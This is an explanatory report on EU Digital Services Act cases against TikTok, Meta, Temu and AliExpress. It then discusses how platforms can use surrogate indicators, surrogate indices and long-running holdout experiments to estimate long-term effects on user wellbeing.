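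| 17 November | Temu | Illegal products | Safeguards | Preliminary |

A *preliminary finding* is the Commission's provisional view that a platform breaks the law, issued before the platform has defended itself and before any final decision. Both final decisions in the table concern marketplaces that sold illegal goods. The cases about feeds are all still preliminary.

### TikTok's addictive design

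In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system as parts of that design. It argued that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It said research shows that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control.

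Besides the mechanism, the Commission judged TikTok's diligence, saying the company had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. KGI's comparison with American court documents suggests that TikTok collects detailed figures on late-night use, so it could probably have included them in its risk assessment.

Those figures are clearly relevant to the risk, and the Commission does not need to measure anyone's wellbeing to show that a company left them out. They would not prove that the feed harms anyone, because a teenager watching TikTok at 1 a.m. may be awake for some other reason.

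The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to use the parental controls. This reasoning is based mostly on how the tools work, and TikTok could answer it with an experiment showing that they reduce use. The Commission examined TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, as well as the scientific literature and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction. It may have seen test results that the public has not, but its announcement does not report any measurement of how TikTok's design affects wellbeing.

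The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings and promised to challenge them "through every means available to us". Cecilia Isola, who had compared the platforms' reports, told Stokel-Walker that the Commission was unlikely to accept changes like those TikTok had already made, such as screen-time limits.

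A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

### Temu's fine

Temu's case concerned illegal products. The Commission found three main faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment, which it set out in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026):

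- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to encounter illegal items.
- It did not properly examine how its recommender system, and the influencers it paid to promote products, could spread those items further.

The Commission proved the second fault partly with products that an independent testing organisation bought from Temu on its behalf. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

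The legal breach was a lack of diligence, and the Commission relied on evidence about outcomes to establish it. Someone who read only Temu's risk assessment might have noticed that it was too general, but the tests also showed that its conclusion was wrong.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did "not reflect the current state of our systems", according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*. Judging an outdated version is a familiar problem, and the Commission had partly allowed for it by also considering an interim assessment from 2025. Even if true, Temu's point would not excuse a poor assessment in 2024, when the duty to assess risks already applied.

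### Temu's action plan

Temu had until 28 August to propose how it would correct the breach. Its plan has five measures, which The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* describes. Temu will:

- analyse the risks specific to its own platform
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk of illegal content spreading
- assess the limits of its content moderation
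- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods
- look at sellers who use its features to promote potentially illegal listings

On 24 September the European Board for Digital Services called the measures in Temu's plan "partially adequate" and warned that the plan lacked detail, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026). On 26 October the Commission accepted the plan as Temu had submitted it, but added instructions for carrying it out. Hancock's *EU nimmt Temu-Plan zur Beilegung des Digital-Services-Act-Streits an* reports that a Temu spokesperson welcomed the approval and said the company's method of assessing risk had developed considerably since 2024.

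Digital Magazin's *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* (2026) points out that the Commission's announcement does not name any metrics. A count of removed listings would be a poor choice for Temu, because it rises both when detection improves and when sellers post more illegal goods. Regular test purchases from a random sample of listings would be much more informative.

Temu has four months to carry out the plan, including an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. It must then give the Commission an independent audit within another four months. If Temu uses all the time allowed, the audit will arrive in late June 2027, about three years after the consumer organisation BEUC filed the complaints that helped start the investigation.

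Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission announced a second finding against the company, this time about its safeguards, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The Commission described Temu's product checks and system of sanctions as ineffective and its content moderation as weak. The May decision had left open whether the safeguards worked, and a better risk assessment would not by itself settle that.

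### Instagram, Facebook and AliExpress

The finding against Meta on 10 July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), names the same four features as the February finding against TikTok and makes a similar complaint about diligence. datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*, quotes the Commission as saying that Meta disregarded available information about the time minors spend on its platforms at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. This complaint is consistent with Instagram's published assessments, which did not list addictive design as a separate risk.

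The Commission went a little further on Meta's safeguards than it had on TikTok's, saying that Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. This is a claim about outcomes, although time spent is only an early step in how a platform affects wellbeing. It is consistent with the small effect of screen-time tools in KGI's comparison. The Commission also doubted that tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page did enough.

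The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Users could still turn autoplay and infinite scroll back on. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision.

Ten days later, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far under the Act. In *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), it found that the marketplace had failed to assess the risk of illegal products properly and to reduce it. According to datalawgy, AliExpress had not properly evaluated whether it had enough staff to review suspect products, and its assessment lacked quantitative metrics. Sellers could evade its compliance checks by listing a product in the wrong category. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa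 a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* adds that the company had overestimated how well its system for detecting and removing illegal products worked.

This last fault resembles the 60% that the company behind the invented feed credited to its safeguards without testing them. If the Commission applied the same standard to social media, an assessment that lists break reminders without figures on their use would probably fail. But AliExpress may still get the decision overturned. The company called it disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026, *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*) and plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

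### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

While the February finding was about how TikTok keeps people watching, the November one, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, is about what they see. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and the Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

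SCL, a British society for technology law, gives a fuller account of the Commission's concerns about TikTok. If a user repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as interest and shows more of them. The Commission says repeated exposure may increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem or worsen an existing eating disorder. It believes that TikTok did not adequately assess this loop, and that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos.

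The Commission also thinks that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want. Suppose, for example, that a feed scores each topic by adding 1 point for every minute watched and subtracting 5 for every press of "not interested". If someone watches 30 minutes of dieting videos and presses the button three times, dieting gains 30 points and loses 15, so the feed still treats it as an interest.

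The Commission suggests four changes:

- rely more on users' explicit preferences
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Dropping viewing time as a signal would be a large change for a short-video feed, because it is usually the main one. It would also leave part of the loop in place. The Commission describes likes as a signal too, so someone who likes every sad video could still end up with a feed full of them. YouTube's history is another reason for caution, since it adopted watch time because clicks were a poor guide to what people valued.

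Regular testing is the most useful item on the list for anyone who doubts the others. TikTok could stop using viewing time to recommend videos to a random group of users, then measure how many similar videos they see and whether their mood changes. The effect on the videos they see might be clear within days, but any effect on mood would take longer to measure.

SocialMag's *TikTok : la Commission européenne accuse l'algorithme de violer le DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission analysed tens of thousands of videos with the help of psychologists, and that some videos users had marked as unwanted reappeared hours or days later. SocialMag is a small outlet and its account needs confirmation. Such an analysis would be good evidence that rabbit holes exist, but much weaker evidence of how much they damage people's mental health.

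According to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*, TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture, and that users have direct control over what they see. At least some of this disagreement should be easy to resolve, because TikTok knows how much weight its algorithm gives each signal and how a feed changes after someone uses the controls.

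### Testing a charger and testing a feed

Suppose an investigator buys 30 chargers at random from a marketplace and 24 fail a safety test. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 60% to 90%. If the marketplace's risk assessment had assumed 5%, the investigator could learn within a few weeks that it was wrong. By contrast, an eight-week study of the invented feed's effect on wellbeing would need millions of people.

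The investigator also needs no comparison group, because whether a charger meets the safety standard doesn't depend on the buyer's circumstances. The main weakness is the choice of products, since testers who pick suspicious-looking listings will find a higher failure rate than an ordinary customer would face. The Commission's announcement doesn't explain how the "selected" chargers were chosen, so its results may not apply to every charger on Temu.

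Some harm from unsafe goods surfaces late. BEUC found phthalates at up to 240 times the legal limit in toys from Temu, and Jahangir notes that these chemicals are linked to reproductive harm. Lawmakers had already set a limit, so a laboratory could check the toys against it without anyone having to follow children for decades.

A regulator could find out within weeks how many 14-year-olds are watching videos after midnight, but no rule says how many is too many. The Commission therefore treated night-time use as something TikTok and Meta should have considered, without having to decide what level would be harmful.

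### How long the cases took

IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) dates the opening of the TikTok investigation to 19 February 2024. Here is how long each finding took from the opening of formal proceedings:

| Case | Opened | Preliminary finding | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 (9 months) | 28 May 2026 (19 months) |
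| Temu, safeguards | 31 October 2024 | 17 November 2026 (over 24 months) | Pending |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 (nearly 24 months) | Pending |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 (26 months) | Pending |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 (over 32 months) | Pending |

The Commission reached its first finding on Temu much faster than its findings on feeds, as the difference in evidence would suggest. But its finding on Temu's safeguards took as long as its first finding on TikTok, even though investigators could buy and test the products in that case too, so the difference in evidence evidently explains only part of the delay.

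In the calculation for the invented feed, an outside team's evidence led to action within a year. Temu's case took almost two years from the opening of proceedings to the accepted plan, and the plan only began the remedy. On that schedule, the outside team's total would rise from 8.5 to 9.5 years.

The Commission took about ten months to go from its first preliminary finding against Temu to a decision, and roughly 17 months in an earlier case against X about transparency. If the pending feed cases fall within that range, decisions would come between December 2026 and July 2027 for TikTok's addictive design, between May and December 2027 for Meta, and between September 2027 and April 2028 for rabbit holes. These estimates are based on only two past cases, and appeals could add years.

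In October 2025, when the case against X was about two years old, Jan Penfrat of EDRi complained about the Commission's pace. He told EUobserver that users needed protection now, "and not in a year or two or three from now" (*TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, likewise urges the Commission to follow up its finding against Meta quickly in *Meta's addictive design* (2026).

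### Is the law clear enough?

In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the Commission is moving too fast on addictive design and that courts may reject its findings. Under the principle of legality, an authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule that was clear enough for the company to know what it required. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Morgan doubts that a platform could have worked out from the text that it had to switch off autoplay by default.

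He adds that the Commission could have made the rule clearer by publishing guidelines on reducing particular risks, which Article 35(3) allows after a public consultation. It has issued guidelines on protecting minors under a different article, but none on addictive design in general. The courts have not clarified the rule either. According to Morgan, in a 2025 judgment involving Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria that financial regulators use.

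Morgan also suggests that the Commission may not need to win in court, because a preliminary finding pressures a company to offer binding commitments, which would spare both sides a long dispute. It also lets the Commission look decisive while governments debate social media bans for children. These claims about motive are hard to verify, although AliExpress avoided a fine on some issues in 2025 by making commitments. Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm and thinks action against the design features is overdue.

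His argument is stronger against the changes the Commission wants than against its complaints about diligence. A company might reasonably say it could not have foreseen a duty to disable autoplay, but it would have a harder time saying it could not have known to look at teenagers' use at night, because Article 34 names both minors and wellbeing. The Commission also presents the design changes as examples, so a platform could propose something else that works.

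Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri had made a more favourable case four months earlier in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They point out that recital 83 mentions behavioural addictions and that the Commission's guidelines on minors list addiction and disrupted sleep among the risks. These texts gave platforms some warning, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and does not itself create a duty, and the guidelines do not cover adults.

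Baranowska and Malgieri agree that the Act does not define wellbeing, and propose a two-part test. The first part is "attention abuse", which a regulator would measure through time spent and exposure to content. The second is harm to autonomy, health or social participation. Autonomy is the most practical of these, because a regulator could show, without diagnosing anyone with an addiction, that a design makes it hard for many people to stop. The test gives platforms a clearer idea of what to measure, but it only partly answers Morgan's objection because it sets no threshold for how much extra time counts as abuse.

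If the AliExpress appeal goes ahead, judges could have an early chance to decide what a diligent assessment and effective safeguards require. A ruling about illegal goods might not settle how those terms apply to compulsive use.

The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could settle more of this. Baranowska and Malgieri suggest that it include a "grey list" of features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A platform that used one would have to show that it had effectively reduced the risk, and combining several could trigger a "black list". The lists would give companies the clear notice Morgan asks for, and would apply to smaller services, such as dating apps, that the systemic risk rules do not cover. Bits of Freedom argues against waiting for the new law, because the Commission can already use the Digital Services Act.

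## Choosing early indicators that stand in for a late outcome

A company that cannot wait years for data on wellbeing can look for an *early indicator*, something it can measure now to predict the late outcome. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, and drug regulators sometimes approve a treatment based on its effect on one. For the invented feed, the company might track how much people use the app at night and how often they say they regret their time on it.

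A small, short trial can often detect effects on indicators like these. If the new ranking raises night use by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 180 people per group to detect it, by Lehr's rule. It is much harder to know what that rise implies for wellbeing two years later.

### Prentice's criterion

It is tempting to choose an indicator because it correlates with the outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice asked for more. According to *Informed decision‐making*, an article on evaluating surrogates, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the indicator to serve also as a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. His main requirement was that the indicator capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

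expected outcome, given indicator and treatment = expected outcome, given indicator alone

Suppose two people use the feed equally at night, one with the old ranking and one with the new. If night use meets the criterion, knowing which ranking each person has does not help predict their later wellbeing.

An indicator can correlate strongly with the outcome and still fail this test. The ranking might affect wellbeing in ways that don't involve night use, for example by showing more upsetting videos during the day. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a medical example in which a treatment improves the indicator but is toxic enough to cancel the survival benefit.

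A third factor might also cause both the indicator and the outcome, as a damaged heart may have done in the arrhythmia trial. Suppose stress keeps people scrolling at night and lowers their later wellbeing, while night use itself does no harm. Night use would then predict low wellbeing, but reducing night use would not improve wellbeing.

*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains that a hidden common cause can break Prentice's criterion even if the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. In the stress example, the new ranking also keeps calm people up, so among people with the same night use, those on the old ranking would tend to be more stressed. The ranking would still help predict wellbeing, despite having no effect on it.

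Researchers often turn Prentice's idea into four checks, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists:

- the treatment improves the outcome
- the treatment improves the indicator
- the indicator and the outcome correlate
- the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant after adjusting for the indicator

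A study can pass the last check just by being too small to find a significant effect. All four checks also require someone to have already measured the late outcome, at least for an earlier treatment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "very high, and probably unrealistic", which seems right for a single indicator of something as broad as wellbeing.

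### The surrogate index

Using several indicators together makes the requirement a little more realistic. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into one prediction of the late outcome, using two datasets:

| Dataset | Treatment | Early indicators | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Older observational data | Not known | Known | Known |

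The older data show how the indicators predict the late outcome. The *surrogate index* is that prediction for each person, and the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's treatment and control groups. In the simplest case, where the prediction is a weighted sum, this becomes:

predicted effect = (effect on indicator 1 × weight 1) + (effect on indicator 2 × weight 2) + …

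The effects come from the experiment and the weights from a regression on the older data. The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing that affects the indicators or the outcome also determines who gets the treatment, once the analysis has adjusted for people's earlier characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the indicators together meet Prentice's criterion.
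- *Comparability*: people with the same indicators and earlier characteristics have the same expected late outcome in both datasets.

The two datasets cannot show whether these assumptions hold, because nobody in either one has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed participants for nine years, so the index's estimates could be checked against the measured long-term effect. In Riverside, the treatment group had 4,405 people and the control group had 1,040. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

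Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They took the weights from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received training there. This table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will continue:

| Early data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
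|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was close to the nine-year effect, while the simpler method gave almost twice the true effect. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its early gains faded. The index accounted for some of this fading because the older data showed how well early employment predicts later employment.

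But after three months the index would have badly underestimated the programme's effect, and only the nine-year results could show that 18 months was enough. The full data also showed that surrogacy failed when the index used nine months or less. The test was fairly easy, because employment in the first 18 months makes up a sixth of the nine-year average, whereas night use is not an early measure of wellbeing in the same way.

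Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A company could then use an index that had already worked for similar programmes. Nobody has such a library for the effects of feeds on wellbeing.

### The index for the invented feed

Suppose older data show that wellbeing after two years is 0.10 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of night use, and 0.20 lower for each standard deviation of reported regret. In a short trial, the new ranking raises night use by 0.3 and regret by 0.05. The index predicts a loss of 0.04:

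| Path | Effect of the ranking | Wellbeing per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | +0.3 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Regret | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| **Predicted effect** | | | **−0.04** |
| Direct effect that bypasses both | | | +0.08 |
| **True effect** | | | **+0.04** |

The direct effect might arise because the new ranking shows more videos from friends, and users then contact those friends more often. If neither indicator reflects this, the company sees only the −0.04 and cancels a feature that would have helped people.

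The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a different ranking lowers night use by 0.3 and regret by 0.05, so the index predicts a 0.04 gain in wellbeing. If the ranking also isolates people from their friends, and this lowers their wellbeing by 0.08, they end up 0.04 worse off. This is the surrogate paradox, as with the arrhythmia drugs. It can happen even though people with less night use and regret generally have higher wellbeing.

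Adding more users to the trial would not fix either mistake. A trial with a million people would estimate the −0.04 precisely and still get the sign wrong. The weights can also be wrong. If stress explains most of the link between night use and wellbeing, and the true weight is −0.02 instead of −0.10, the predicted loss shrinks from 0.04 to 0.016.

The company could ask how large a direct effect would change its decision. Here, any direct effect above +0.04 reverses the sign of the total. If the company has good reason to think that the direct effect is between −0.03 and +0.03, and it trusts the weights, the total is between −0.07 and −0.01, so the feature is harmful across the whole range. Athey and colleagues derive a general version of this calculation. They also prove that if the outcome can take any value and the size of the direct effect has no known limit, the data cannot rule out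 any true effect.

### How often platforms see a reversal

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

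They also found it hard to beat the simplest indicator, the early effect on the metric the company cares about in the long run. For wellbeing, this would be the effect at eight weeks, which in the invented feed is too small for an ordinary trial to detect.

The exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off several quality terms in its ranking, including one that targeted clickbait. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

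This is useful evidence that not every short test is misleading, but it is weak evidence about wellbeing because the long-term outcomes were mainly business results, such as how many people still used the service months later. Sigerson and colleagues also note that companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so less is known about how those effects would have developed.

The workshop's participants preferred to learn the weights from past experiments rather than from observational data, because keen users tend to be active both now and later, whatever the company does. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some had the wrong sign.

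Past experiments can mislead too. Suppose a company randomly splits its users into two groups many times without changing anything for either group. By chance, one group will sometimes contain more of the keen users and score higher on both early and late activity. An analyst comparing these experiments would find a strong link between early and late "effects", though every true effect was zero. One remedy is to divide each real experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the chance errors in the two measurements are no longer correlated.

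### Falling injury rates at Texas City

People can also use an indicator that is accurate about one danger to judge another. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions in the refining process. BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both. Those rates had improved considerably, and the panel concluded that BP had mistaken the improvement for a sign of acceptable process safety, which created "a false sense of confidence".

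The injury rate was a reasonable measure of falls and crashes. But a company can prevent those with training and protective equipment while its pressure vessels corrode. Major explosions are also so rare that an unsafe refinery can go years without one.

The panel found these problems at BP's refineries:

- tolerance of serious departures from safe operating practices
- overdue inspections and tests of equipment
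- audits that found the same faults again, which suggested that nobody had corrected the causes
- reports to senior management that combined the refineries' results, so that one refinery's problems no longer showed separately

BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated, so better indicators alone would not have been enough. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, so its report does not show that relying on injury rates led to the 15 deaths.

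The panel recommended that BP use both lagging and leading indicators. A *lagging indicator* measures failures after they happen, such as the number of unexpected leaks. A *leading indicator* measures something that is thought to come before a failure, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. The panel warned that leading indicators are imperfect predictors, since equipment can fail just after an inspection.

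For the invented feed, a fall in measured wellbeing would be a lagging indicator, and the share of teenagers watching after midnight could be a leading one. The Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding a similar figure. A platform's equivalent of BP's injury rate might be the number of rule-breaking videos that users see. This number matters, but it could fall every year while videos with harmless content kept more and more people awake.

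### Proxies for long-term user value

Recent work on recommender systems looks for better signals than clicks and watch time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines its goal as serving the preferences people have when they think ahead. It treats settings where users state what they want as the most robust evidence. When few people use such settings, it suggests looking at which accounts users follow, surveying users, or predicting how those not surveyed would answer.

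KGI also suggests surveying users about regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform's design is failing them. These are sensible indicators for the feed because they can separate wanted use from compulsive use. But they would miss a late harm that users never connect with the app.

Other researchers use behaviour that seems more deliberate than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) treats a user's return to a saved item as an indicator of long-term retention, and reports that encouraging such returns improved retention in an experiment with 24 million users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that questionnaires reflect satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does, though far fewer people answer them.

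Researchers are also testing how to choose between proxies. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes picking the proxy with the highest correlation as standard practice. It instead combines correlation with how often the proxy gets the direction of the long-term effect right and how fragile the proxy is. Direction is useful because a company deciding whether to launch a feature first needs to know whether the long-term effect is positive or negative. One of the paper's tests simulated 30 experiments using data from 7,176 users of a short-video platform.

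In that test, however, the "long-term outcome" was total watch time or retention, which is a common limitation. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that a feed can keep its users for years because it is good for them or because they find it hard to stop, so a proxy that predicts retention perfectly may reveal little about wellbeing. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how users' experience of recommenders changes over time, including how long a change takes to have an effect.

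### When the indicator becomes a target

Even a good indicator can stop predicting the late outcome when a company starts to optimise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a case that one participant called "metric gaming". Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day 7. Activity that day would rise because of the notification, not because people liked the service more, so it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

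Athey and colleagues use clickbait to make the same point. If an index is built from data on informative advertisements, clicks may predict purchases quite well. An advertisement that attracts clicks without making anyone want the product would then score too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, because clickbait is less likely to raise both.

In the invented feed, suppose the company tells its engineers to cut night use by 0.3 standard deviations. They could stop rewarding minutes after midnight, so that people go to bed earlier and late wellbeing rises by 0.03. Or they could use notifications to move the same viewing to 5 a.m., outside the hours that count as night. The index would predict a gain of 0.03 in both cases, but in the second, users would lose sleep by waking earlier.

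This can happen without anyone cheating. If the company trains its ranking to lower reported regret, the system might learn to show an especially pleasant video just before the survey. The company could reduce this risk by keeping one measure, such as a separate survey of sleep, out of the ranking's training data and staff targets. If regret fell but sleep did not improve, the company would have reason to doubt the index.

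An index can also go out of date without anyone optimising it. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind, and that one learned from old experiments can become misleading as the product changes. The company should therefore check its index again when:

- the ranking starts to optimise one of the indicators, or staff bonuses depend on it
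- a new feature could affect users by a different route
- the feed reaches a different group of users, such as younger teenagers
- the company changes how it measures an indicator

Checking an index's prediction can take fewer people than detecting the harm directly. To detect a true loss of 0.04 after two years, the company would need 10,000 people per group. But if the index predicts −0.04 and the true effect is +0.04, the gap is 0.08, and about 2,500 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing the prediction was wrong. The company would still have to keep some users on the old ranking for two years.

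## Running long experiments with a control group held back

Platforms run short tests all the time but seldom keep users on an old version for that long. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. When a test ends, the company usually gives everyone the version it prefers, which leaves no comparison group.

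A holdout keeps a comparison group after the launch. If the example feed has 45 million users, holding back 1% leaves 450,000 people on the old ranking. Even if only a tenth of them answer a wellbeing survey, 45,000 responses are enough to detect harm that builds up over a year. Because users are held back at random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the new ranking.

### What to hold back and what to measure

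The company can withhold from the control group a single feature, such as ranking by minutes, or every change it makes after a certain date. Withholding one feature shows that feature's effect more clearly. But engineers have to keep the old code running alongside the new, and a platform may change its ranking hundreds of times a year, so the company can do this for only a few changes.

The experiment also has to measure something besides engagement. The company behind the hypothetical feed might ask both groups about sleep, regret and life satisfaction every few months. It should choose the questions before launch, so that nobody can later pick the ones that make the feed look good.

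Sometimes a platform already has a suitable control group. Collis recalls in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that he and his colleagues "stumbled upon" one at Facebook, which had shown some users no ads in order to measure the combined effect of many tests. They used it for a nine-year study. A regulator could start by asking a platform which control groups it already holds back.

### How Google measured learning

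Showing more ads next to search results brings in more clicks immediately, but people who see a lot of poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness". They could not measure it just by tracking clicks during a test, because the season and other changes to the system also affect clicks, often more than ads blindness does.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used a *post-period* to measure the lasting effect of seeing extra ads. After one group has seen extra ads for months, both groups go back to the same ads. Any remaining difference in their behavior must come from what they experienced earlier.

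Suppose the group with extra ads clicks 16 times per 100 searches on the first day and 13.5 times after three months. Some of this 16% fall may be seasonal. In the post-period, this group clicks 9 times per 100 searches and the control group 10 times, so learning has reduced clicks by 10%.

This method measures learning only after the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, Google also showed the extra ads to a second group, made up of different people each day. These people had seen almost only normal ads, so they had not learned to ignore the extra ones. If they click 15 times per 100 searches on a day when the long-exposed group clicks 13.5 times, the learning effect is again 10%.

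The studies usually lasted about three months. The researchers' paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that learning depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, judged by their relevance and the pages they led to. Google made two main changes as a result:

- In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear, to take account of each ad's long-term effect and give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.
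- It cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked at Google, say the second change was good for both users and the business. That probably made it easier to accept, since Google loses money when users ignore ads. The company behind the invented feed loses nothing directly when its users sleep badly, so the same kind of evidence might not lead it to act.

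A post-period could show whether harm from a feed's new ranking continues after users stop seeing it. After two years, the company could move some users back to the old ranking and check whether they still went to bed later than the holdout. This would help estimate how long the harm takes to reverse, but it would not detect a harm that stopped as soon as the ranking changed, however severe.

Personalised feeds also complicate the comparison because the recommender learns along with the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a good cause raised engagement even after it ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender learning from users' behaviour during the campaign. Two groups could therefore return to the same ranking formula and still see different videos. The company might have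 to clear both groups' viewing histories to find out what the users themselves had learned.

### Pandora's 21 months of advertising

A three-month experiment would have been too short at Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million Pandora listeners. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got different combinations of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% kept the usual schedule.

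In practice, the group with the most advertising heard about 5.0 ads an hour and the group with the least heard 2.7. Pandora could not always find an ad to fill a slot, and it varied the schedule only in its mobile app.

A 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2% at the start of the experiment and by 0.7% at the end. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have missed about two-thirds of it. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only 18% came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora.

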